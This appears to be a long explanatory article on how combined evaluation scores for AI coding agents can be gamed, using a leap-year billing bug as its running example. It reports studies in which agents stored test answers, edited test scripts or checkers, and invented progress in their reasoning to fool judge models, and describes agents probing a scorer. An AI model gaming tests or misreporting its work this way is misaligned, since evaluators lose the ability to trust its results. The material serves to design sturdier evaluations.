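# Who can manipulate a combined evaluation score for AI work, and how to weight its inputs

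## The combined score and the pressure on it

A combined score is one number or label that an evaluator makes from several pieces of evidence, called signals, about a job done by an AI system. Evaluators use combined scores to compare agents, choose among attempts at the same job, and train new agents. They need them mostly where no automatic check can settle whether the work is right. However, somebody can usually raise a signal without improving the work.

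Suppose a company's billing program crashes when it adds one month to 31 January. The company (the requester) asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix the bug. The right answer is the last day of February, which is the 28th, or the 29th in leap years. The evaluator runs hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see while it works, and all of them happen to use dates in 2025 and 2026. The agent writes a rule that turns any impossible February date into the 28th. The rule passes every test, but because 2028 is a leap year, the program will bill customers a day early that February.

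Real test suites have the same kind of hole. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in how seaborn, a Python plotting package, handled missing values in the two inputs to a curve-fitting routine. The test checked only data in which both inputs had missing values, so an incomplete patch could pass. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how common such holes are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. The model Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the issues. Language-model auditors then wrote new tests for each accepted patch, and a new test counted only if the model's patch failed it and the known correct patch passed it. With the new tests, the pass rate fell to 58.2%. The 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 issues, not of the passing patches as the paper words it, so nearly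 a third of the patches that had passed failed the new tests. This estimate could be too high, because a patch may differ from the reference on an input nobody cares about, or too low, because a search for failing inputs can miss some.

So the evaluator in the date example adds four more signals. A judge model (a language model that grades work) marks the agent's explanation together with its trace, the record of its reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. The requester rates the result. Another AI agent gives a peer rating. Now and then a human expert audits a job in depth. The simplest way to combine all this is a weighted sum:

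$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + w_5x_5$$

Each $x$ is a signal, here put on a scale from 0 to 1, and each $w$ is a weight, the number of points that a full-scale rise in that signal adds to the total. With weights invented for illustration, the flawed patch might score like this:

| | Signal | Weight | Value | Adds to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Share of hidden tests passed | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
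| x2 | Judge model's mark for explanation and trace | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| x3 | Requester's rating, four stars out of five | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| x4 | Peer rating | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| x5 | Audit (none held, so the average of past audits) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| | Total | | | 0.78 |

A signal's effect on the total depends on its scale as well as its weight. If the evaluator entered the stars as raw numbers from 1 to 5 without converting them, a fifth star would add 0.20 to the total instead of 0.05, and the requester's opinion would count four times as much as intended. Even a heavily weighted signal doesn't affect the ranking if every candidate scores the same on it. If ten candidate patches all pass every hidden test, the tests add 0.40 to each total, and the other four signals determine the ranking.

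### Goodhart's law and Goodhart pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains. Requesters' ratings may track code quality quite well while nobody is trying to raise them. Once an agent's training or a vendor's sales depend on those ratings, the past correlation is poor evidence that they still track quality.

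The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) adopts Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. In the regressional variant, scores are partly luck, so picking the highest of many scores partly selects for luck. In the extremal variant, a link between score and quality that holds for ordinary work can break at the extremes. For example, longer explanations may go with more careful fixes up to a page, but with padding beyond that. In the causal variant, score and quality share a cause, such as careful work, and optimisation can raise the score without it. In the adversarial variant, an agent actively exploits the gap between score and goal. Truong and Koyejo expect the adversarial variant to dominate in competitive AI evaluation. That seems right for leaderboards, but the other three need no adversary and can do considerable damage within a single training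 run.

Goodhart pressure here means the gain in the combined score that an agent, or the training process, gets from inflating one signal a little further. Goodhart's law does not give the size of this gain, but it is easy to calculate for a weighted sum. Raising $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises $S$ by $w_i\delta$, so the pressure per unit of signal equals the weight until the signal reaches the top of its scale, where the pressure drops to zero. Changing the weights therefore changes the pressure. The effort needed to inflate a signal is a separate quantity, the signal's resistance to manipulation.

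In the date example, a more persuasive explanation that raises the judge model's mark from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.03 to the total. Fixing the leap-year bug adds nothing through the hidden tests, because none of them uses a leap year. The fix is rewarded only if the requester, the peer or an auditor notices it.

The sum also cannot make one signal depend on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a reward that added a correctness term to a bonus for grounding answers in retrieved evidence and penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. It reports that this reward was easy to tune and produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But the other terms applied whether or not the answer was correct, so a model could still earn the grounding bonus with a wrong answer.

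### Inflation and improvement

Pressure on a signal can have good or bad effects. An agent trying to earn better requester ratings might fix the leap-year fault, or it might flatter the requester. Inflation is the part of a rise in a signal or score that isn't explained by better work. If the rating rises by 0.3 and better code explains 0.1 of that, the inflation is 0.2.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the distinction in causal terms. They imagine a company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, and applicants who respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the response is improvement, because it changes both their predicted skill and their actual skill. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the extra contributions change only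 the prediction, which is gaming. The test is the counterfactual question of what an applicant's skill would have been had she changed her features in this way. The improvement a rule brings about is the average quality after people respond to it minus the average quality before.

An evaluator can't simply drop every signal that does not cause good work, because rewarding such a signal can still improve the work. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a cause $X$ raises quality $Y$, quality raises a visible symptom $Z$, and the decision rule uses only $Z$. People can change $X$, $Z$ or both, with some effort. When changing both takes less effort than changing $Z$ alone, the rule improves quality even though it rewards only the symptom.

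An agent's explanation is a symptom of this kind, since prose written after the fact does not make a patch correct. But suppose the judge model gives high marks only to explanations that report what the program did on particular dates. If the easiest way to write one is to run the program on those dates, pressure on the explanation leads to more testing, and the agent may well find the leap-year fault, but if inventing the results is easier, the pressure leads the agent to invent them. The evaluator cannot tell which will happen from the weights, or from a correlation between explanation marks and code quality in old data. An inflation test gives more direct evidence. In this test, the evaluator holds the work fixed, changes only what one party controls, and records how far the signal moves.

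### Selection without intent

All of this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to get a high score and has no information about how the evaluator computes it. In best-of-many selection, for example, the evaluator asks for $n$ patches, scores them all and keeps the top one. The agent writes each patch as it always would. If some of its explanations happen to be padded and the judge model gives padded explanations higher scores, the evaluator keeps the patches with padded explanations more often.

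Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a small artificial case that shows how far this can go. A generator can produce five outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the scorer gives them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The scorer is roughly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. If $F_i$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output $i$, then the best of $n$ draws is output $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$. Putting the five values through that formula gives:

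| Draws per job | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Picking the highest-scoring of eight patches more than doubles the real quality. With a hundred, the winner is worse on average than a patch taken at random, even though the winning score keeps rising. The generator never changed, so it cannot have learned anything about the scorer. These numbers are made up, and other scoring errors give other curves. For example, a scorer that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, since the ranking stays correct. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and collapse for language models and calls it a winner's curse. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports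 a related pattern in robot control models, where a larger pool of candidate actions led selection towards actions whose predicted scores were too high.

Training does something similar and makes it last. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a habit that earned an extra 0.03 by accident becomes more common. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the result with an agent that splits a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality. The agent behaves as if each aspect had a weight of

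$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$$

where $w_i$ is what the aspect is really worth, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation (zero if the evaluation does not cover it), and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. With $\lambda$ at one half, an aspect that the evaluation weights at twice its worth gets 1.5 times its proper weight, and one that it ignores gets half. Leap-year dates would be in the ignored group. Wang and Huang are explicit that the agent need not literally maximise anything, provided that its behaviour looks as if it did. Their model is about misplaced effort, and the agent in it really does improve whatever the evaluation covers. Inflation is a further loss on top of that.

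Manipulating a score can take little planning, as a case from production shows. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated codebases from 1 to 5 and a second rewrote the first one's instructions, keeping whichever version came closest to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The rater then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing value. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the rater's usual 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted that version, even though every component had worked as specified.

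Deliberate gaming differs because it depends on the agent's beliefs about how the evaluator will score it. For example, an agent might work out which dates the tests probably use and write a patch that returns the right answer only for those dates. This happens, but it may not cause most of the gap. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, compares scores on visible and held-out tests. One of its programs scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Yet manual inspection of representative programs found that deliberate exploits were rare. A much larger share of failures came from parts that worked separately but failed together, such as a database whose handlers for individual query types each passed their own test. Searching traces for signs of bad intent would not detect those failures.

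People and companies can also push a signal up, sometimes without the agent's involvement. Truong and Koyejo cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on disclosure. Scores jumped after the first edition, and they attribute the jump to companies learning which indicators the index counted and disclosing accordingly. The vendor of the coding agent could do much the same by sending rating requests only to customers it expects to be pleased. Inflation of 0.03 looks the same in the combined score whatever caused it, but intent still matters for blame and for choosing a remedy, since a penalty can deter a vendor but can't prevent accidental selection bias.

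### Why evaluators combine signals

The reason to combine signals is that each covers gaps in the others. Hidden tests run the code, but only on the dates somebody thought of. The trace may show that the agent never tried a leap year. The requester knows that the program sends out bills, which the tests do not record, and the peer agent can read the new rule and ask about 29 February. An audit can check almost anything, but it takes too many resources to do often. Wahi's field report mostly lists ways in which judge models fail, but he keeps one in his own system because no mechanical rule can check whether an instruction generalises or merely encodes one case. He wants the judge model's verdict to be one of several inputs, and he wants mechanical checks to be able to overrule it.

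Combining scores can also reduce the benefit of exploiting any single evaluator. If one grader rates a patch very highly and three give it middling scores, a cautious evaluator can prefer another patch that all four rate fairly highly. This works to the extent that the graders' mistakes are independent. Wahi's framework paper warns that a panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose what all its members miss.

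The drawback is that a high score on one signal can offset a low score on another. Suppose the agent's patch fails a quarter of the hidden tests, which takes 0.10 off its total of 0.78. Raising the explanation mark, the requester's rating and the peer rating to the top of their scales adds 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. The total is now 0.80, higher than when the patch passed every test. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that a sum can go wrong even when every signal in it is sound. In its example, a small language model gets one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The paper claims that adding these rewards without giving either priority can favour brevity over correctness.

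Whether an extra signal helps therefore depends partly on arithmetic. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which signal $i$ would separate a right patch from a wrong one if nobody inflated it, and $g_i$ the inflation that the wrong patch receives. The signal moves the comparison by $w_i(d_i - g_i)$ in favour of the right patch. An audit that catches the leap-year fault has a $d$ of 1 and, with an honest auditor, a $g$ near 0, so it contributes the full 0.20 when it takes place. If an honest explanation of the right patch would earn 0.1 more than an honest explanation of the wrong one, and better prose can add 0.3 to the wrong patch's score, the explanation moves the comparison by 0.02 in favour of the wrong patch. The evaluator can estimate $d_i$ from old data. Old data is not much use for estimating $g_i$, because inflation depends on what the people and systems that control each input will do once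 the score counts for something, and no single party controls all five inputs.

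## Listing who can change each input

An evaluator can work out who controls each of the five inputs before anyone has tried to game them. For each input, the evaluator asks four questions:

- Who writes it?
- Who decides what that writer sees?
- Who chooses or pays the writer?
- Who can alter the record afterwards, or change the weights?

The list for each input should include everyone who can influence it, as well as whoever writes it. An honest auditor can miss the leap-year bug if she spends her two hours on the files that the agent's explanation points to, and an honest customer can give five stars because the agent told him the bug was gone. Motive shouldn't matter for inclusion, since selection can inflate a score without anybody intending it. File permissions, contracts and payment records are better evidence of who can change an input than descriptions of how the process should work.

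For the date example, the table might look like this. The developer is the company that builds and sells the coding agent.

| Input | Who writes it | Who decides what the writer sees | Who chooses or pays the writer | Who can alter the record or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The evaluator's test author; a test program produces the result | The requester, through the bug report; the agent, through its code and any other file the test program loads | The evaluator | The evaluator; the agent, if it can write to the test files |
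| Judge model's mark | The judge model | The agent, through its explanation and trace; the evaluator, through the grading instructions | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Requester's rating | The requester | The agent, through its explanation; the developer, through the rating form | The developer, if it picks which customers to ask | The evaluator; the developer, if its website collects the ratings |
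| Peer rating | Another AI agent | The agent, through its patch and explanation | The evaluator; the company that built the peer | The evaluator |
| Audit | A human expert | The agent, through its explanation and trace; the evaluator, through the time and access it allows | The evaluator; the developer, if it pays for the audit | The evaluator |
| Choice of agent version and jobs | The developer | The evaluator, through the scores it reports back | The developer | The evaluator, if it lets developers withdraw scores |

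The developer's choice of version and jobs is not a signal and has no weight, but it determines which work the five signals describe.

### Counting by party

The agent can do more harm than it appears from the list of signals, because its explanation reaches others besides the judge model. Apart from the patch, the agent writes only its explanation and trace for the evaluator to grade, and the judge model's mark for those has a weight of 0.1. But the requester doesn't read code and relies on the explanation to know what changed. The peer agent probably reads it before the patch, and the auditor uses it to decide where to look.

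Suppose the explanation is confident and well organised but falsely claims that the program now handles every month-end date. That claim can raise the judge model's mark, the requester's rating, the peer rating and the audit, which together have a weight of 0.6. An evaluator may mistake these four favourable opinions for four separate confirmations, when all four rely on the same sentence and none is based on testing the program with 29 February. The weights have to allow for this overlap.

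So the evaluator should go through the table again party by party and list every input that a single action by that party could change. Other parties can also affect more inputs than they seemed to. The requester writes one rating, but the requester's bug report also guides the test author, the peer and the auditor. If the report mentions only January 2026, all three are less likely to think about 2028. If one company supplies the models behind the agent, the peer and the judge, it belongs in three rows, even though each row names a different system.

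Some of this influence is easy to remove. If the peer has to commit to a rating before it sees the explanation, the explanation can't affect that rating. But the peer then also can't use whatever true information the explanation contains.

### The test row in full

The tests have the highest weight in the example largely because good prose can't change their results. They can still go wrong in several places.

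The evaluator's test author writes the tests, usually starting from the bug report and the existing code. Gaps in the tests are mostly honest oversights, like the missing leap year. But the agent can also change what the test program reads, because it supplies the code and often works in the same folder as the tests.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark that deliberately makes tampering easy. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, they gave the agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. They held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. To detect cheating, they ran the held-back tests, checked for edits to the test files, and asked judge models to read the problem and the final code.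 A person reviewed the flagged submissions.

Cheating here meant storing the answers to known test cases instead of computing them, or changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues counted heuristic solutions separately. These use a shortcut that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem, like the rule that turns every impossible February date into the 28th.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex stored answers on one problem and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, on three. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once. Claude Code used heuristics much more often, on about a fifth of the problems. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. On those, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are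 too few for precise rates, but the contrast is large. It makes sense because cheating may be the only way to pass tests that reject a correct solution, so poor tests encourage manipulation as well as measuring badly.

Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-back test. Seven of these were cheating, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. On the sound problems, no submission with stored answers passed the held-back tests, but three heuristic solutions from Claude Code did, because the test cases covered the possible inputs badly. Held-back tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones miss the same kinds of inputs, just as more dates from 2025 and 2026 would not have caught the leap-year bug.

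A check for file edits showed that Gemini CLI changed the test script once and deleted it several times. Its solution was correct each time, so the edits didn't help it. They are still worth recording because the same access would let an agent pass with a wrong solution.

The judge models did best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and, as far as the reviewers could tell, missed no cheating. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on that result.

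The judges read submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which together had stored answers on only about four sound problems. A judge that misses half of all cheating would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that some method had flagged, so cheating that got past every method would not show up. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that earlier work found judges substantially worse on SWE-bench issues, which are closer to the billing bug.

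An agent with write access can also change files other than the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining numbers to reach a target. The model returned two files, one with the numbers, the target and its answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer. During training, the model earned reward if the returned check passed. Because the arithmetic is easy to verify, they could also compute whether the answer solved the original puzzle. They counted a run as cheating when the check passed but the answer did not solve the original puzzle.

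Only two of eight models trained directly on this reward learned to cheat. Models were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before the same training. All of these solutions had passed the check, but about 1.2% were cheats. After this, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of the puzzles, practically always by replacing the check. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without those examples did so on about 60%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. A read-only test file would have stopped the larger model but not the smaller one, which never touched the tests. It is safer for the evaluator to take only the patch from the agent and run it against its own clean copy of everything else.

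Khalifa and colleagues also warn that, on ordinary coding problems, a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug. One of their examples adds up time intervals correctly unless they overlap, and no visible test included overlapping intervals. They therefore used another language model to look for signs of exploitation, such as values copied from the visible tests. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, so the "cheating" label is also noisy.

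Telling cheating from ordinary bugs matters when the evaluator wants to know how manipulable the tests are, or whether to distrust the agent's other work. The evaluator's purpose also affects which runs to count. Khalifa and colleagues calculate the cheating rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a failed attempt earns no reward and mostly reflects weak ability. This rate would leave out agents like those Gabor and colleagues found, which stored a few answers and still failed the visible tests. An evaluator concerned with inflated scores can ignore those failed attempts, but one monitoring the agent's behaviour should include them.

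Agents may also seek out the scorer itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys.

Even a well-protected test set leaks through the scores the evaluator reports. If a developer changes one answer and its total rises by one task, it learns that the new answer is right without seeing the test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk. The competition platform Kaggle reduces this leak by reporting live scores on one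 part of the test set and withholding scores on another part until the competition ends.

### The developer's choices

The developer can raise a score by choosing which version of its agent the evaluator sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

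If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions of one model resemble each other, so the effect should be smaller. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimates that picking the best of 27 related versions requires as strict a statistical threshold as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are. The larger problem is that outsiders don't know how many versions there were, so no fixed correction works. Even without a correction, only 3 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard passed the threshold.

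Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it does not remove the inflation, because a company with 27 versions to submit still gains more from picking the best than a company with two.

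Choosing among attempts can also bring real improvement. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares scores on checks available during development with scores on hidden workloads. Across 294 task-model pairs, a random attempt scored 25.8 points on the hidden workloads. Picking the best of eight attempts by development score raised this to 32.2, and picking the best by hidden score would have raised it to 38.0. Selecting by development score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, even though 134 of 896 software attempts passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

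The gain in *OWE-Bench* is believable because one measurement picked the winner and a separate one scored it. On a leaderboard, the same votes often do both. An evaluator can keep the two separate by splitting the tasks at random, ranking the agents on one half and reporting the winner's score on the other. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses 200 such splits per benchmark to check a statistical correction for the luck in top scores, and finds that the correction substantially reduces the average error. Splitting makes the results noisier, since each half contains fewer tasks.

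The developer can also train for the tasks it expects the evaluator to use. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and reward performance, the developer builds a model, and the evaluator scores it. Society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no incentive to do well on anything else, and the paper proves that no such list can guarantee the best outcome.

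Their remedy is to draw tasks at random from a private set. The developer then does best by training for everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator doesn't have. In the date example, a developer who suspects there might be a leap-year test has a reason to handle leap years even though no such test exists. The benefit depends on that suspicion, so a developer who has correctly guessed that all the tests use 2025 and 2026 has no such reason.

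Secrecy also wears off. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, and there are $|F|$ relevant tasks in total, then the loss in real-world quality compared with the best possible model satisfies

$$\Delta_t \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where $B$ is the largest difference between any two models on any one task. This starts from the favourable case in which the developer's initial beliefs match what society needs. The average loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the bound is informative only while $kt$ is less than a third of $|F|$. With 400 relevant tasks and 10 revealed per round, it stops saying anything after 13 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover by adding tasks where it finds gaps in its coverage, for example after complaints from users. Their support for all this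 is mathematical proof and a simulation built on exam-question data, so it remains open how strongly real developers respond.

### The inflation test

The table shows who could move a signal, and the inflation test measures how far. It goes as follows:

1. Pick one party and one thing it controls, such as the agent and the wording of its message to the requester.
2. Collect finished jobs of known quality, some right and some wrong.
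3. Make a second version of each job in which only that one thing differs. Check that the patch is identical and that the new wording adds no true information about it.
4. Get ratings for both versions from the signal's usual kind of writer, without revealing which version is which. No requester should see both.
5. Subtract the original rating from the new one for each job, and average the differences.
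6. Damage some of the work for real and check that the signal falls. A signal that never moves would pass every inflation test and be useless.
7. Record how much time and money the manipulation took, which any estimate of resistance also needs.

If $x_i$ is the rating of job $i$ and $x_i'$ is the rating of its altered version, the average inflation over $n$ jobs is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i' - x_i)$$

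Suppose that polishing the message on 50 jobs raises the requester's rating by 0.12 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.028, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.18. With a weight of 0.2, the average rise adds only 0.024 to the combined score. But if right patches are normally rated 0.10 higher than wrong ones, a rise of 0.12 would, on average, put a wrong patch with a polished message above a right patch without one.

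The same experiment should record every signal the message can affect, because the party table shows that several may rise together. Other inputs need different tests. To check the hidden tests, a tester keeps the patch the same and changes anything else the agent could write to, which should not change the result. To test the developer's influence, the evaluator can enter several identical copies of one agent under different names and measure how far the best copy scores above the average. Traces need extra care because changing a trace may also change the evidence about how the agent did the work.

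Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, ran paired experiments of this kind on automatic methods for grading text. They propose three principles for a grading method: its scores should correlate with human ratings, fall when someone removes or corrupts relevant information, and not rise when someone changes the text to gain marks without adding relevant information. The manipulations included rephrasing, appending empty filler sentences, and making every claim more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. They applied these to peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and counted a failure whenever the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

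Judge models agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. On the four datasets with human ratings, the judge GPT-5-mini had rank correlations with those ratings of 0.26 to 0.63. Across the four judge models in the study, manipulation succeeded in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. An evaluator who checked only the correlation would have picked the judge models without learning that they were easy to manipulate.

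The alternatives that held up best compare a text with a reference text on the same subject. One breaks the reference into single claims and asks a language model whether the candidate text supports each of them. It then subtracts the candidate's support for claims from an unrelated reference. Generic padding supports both sets about equally, so it mostly cancels out. The idea comes from a result in information theory. If $X$ is the candidate, $Y$ the reference and $\sigma$ any rewriting done without further information about $Y$, then

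$$I(\sigma(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much information two texts share. A real grading method only estimates this quantity. If its average error is never more than $\varepsilon$, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$, but nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is for manipulations outside the experiment.

This method failed none of the 30 manipulation tests and only 3 of 37 tests with damaged text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as an ordinary judge but robust when used in this method, so the improvement came from the comparison, not from a better model. However, the method agreed less closely with people, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.47. It also needs a reference, which in the date example might be a second engineer's account of what the corrected program does on particular dates. The evaluator would have to pay for that account.

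Some of the failures may overstate how easy the judges are to manipulate. Rephrasing a muddled review can make it more useful, and then a higher mark is partly deserved. The effects also vary in size. On reviews of machine-learning papers, rephrasing raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Passing a test means only that Xu and colleagues found no significant rise in marks, and a small sample makes a real rise easier to miss.

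They also say that they chose their manipulations in advance, whereas a model in training can discover new ones. They recommend adding an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. An evaluator could do this by paying testers for each point they add to the score of a fixed patch. The time testers spend would then be a direct estimate of the signal's resistance to manipulation.

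## Checking what the agent writes about its own work

The judge model in the date example reads the agent's closing explanation together with its trace. A trace mixes writing by different authors, and the agent can polish some of it far more easily than the rest. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, writes a trace of $K$ steps as

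$$T = \big((o_i, c_i, a_i)\big)_{i=1}^{K}$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation, meaning what the environment showed the agent at step $i$. The agent's written reasoning is $c_i$, and $a_i$ is the action it then took. For the coding agent, the parts look like this:

| Part | Who writes it | Example | What the agent must do to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and closing explanation | The agent | A claim that every month-end date now works | Choose other words |
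| Actions | The agent acts, and the system records it | Editing the billing file; running the program on 31 January 2026 | Do something else |
| Observations | The environment | The date that the program printed | Make the program or its surroundings behave differently |

The agent can freely reword only its reasoning and explanation. This limit is weaker for coding agents than for the web agents in *Gaming the Judge*, which had no control over the websites they visited. A coding agent can put prose into an action, such as a code comment. It can also write a script that prints a success message without testing anything, and the system will record that message as output. So an evaluator should treat code comments as explanation and check which command produced an output before counting it as evidence.

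The log also has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, such as write-once accounts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Rewording the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* began with a case study on 50 web tasks. Two agents ran on the same model, with instructions that differed only in how to describe their progress. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but the judge models overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

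Tone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the study's main experiment, GPT-4o passed 29% of failed runs with their reasoning unedited, so an agent that wrote plainly would also have benefited from some leniency. Telling an agent how to write may also change what it does.

The main experiment removes that second problem because it is an inflation test, in which the actions and screenshots stay fixed and only the reasoning changes. It used 800 runs covering 659 web tasks. A language model rewrote the reasoning in five ways. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. The other three misled the reader by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems it didn't have, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it. Nine judge models then passed or failed each run.

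The main measure is the rise in the false positive rate (FPR), the share of failed runs that a judge passes:

$$\Delta\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}(\tilde{T}) - \text{FPR}(T)$$

where $\tilde{T}$ is the trace with rewritten reasoning. Invented progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Style changes such as a confident tone typically added 5 to 10 points, and sounding deliberate had the smallest effect. The difference makes sense, since a judge that takes statements at face value gets a new fact from invented progress and only a mood from a confident tone.

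The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 90%", is relative to each judge's starting rate. Relative figures can mislead here. Blaming the website raised o4-mini's false positives by 117%, which sounds worse than anything that happened to GPT-4o, but the starting rate was 6% and the rise only 7.5 points. For a combined score the points matter, and so does how often the judge passes work that really succeeded. Putting these together for four of the judges gives the following:

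| Judge model | Real successes passed | Failed runs passed, original reasoning | Failed runs passed, invented progress | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 14% | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 23% | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 56% | 35 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 78% | 13 |

The last column is the second column minus the fourth, calculated before rounding. It corresponds to $d_i - g_i$, the separation between right and wrong work minus the inflation of the wrong work's score. By this measure, the GPT-4o judge still helps after the manipulation, though much less than before, and Pixtral-12B hardly helps at all. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed how easily a judge could be manipulated. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost identical F1 scores on the original traces (F1 combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its passes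 that are correct), but invented progress shifted GPT-4o's judgments more than three times as much.

In one failure similar to the billing bug, an agent had to book a hot-spring package starting on 30 March but clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, marked the run as failed. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to state the correct date, the same judge passed the run, even though the click on 31 March was still in the trace.

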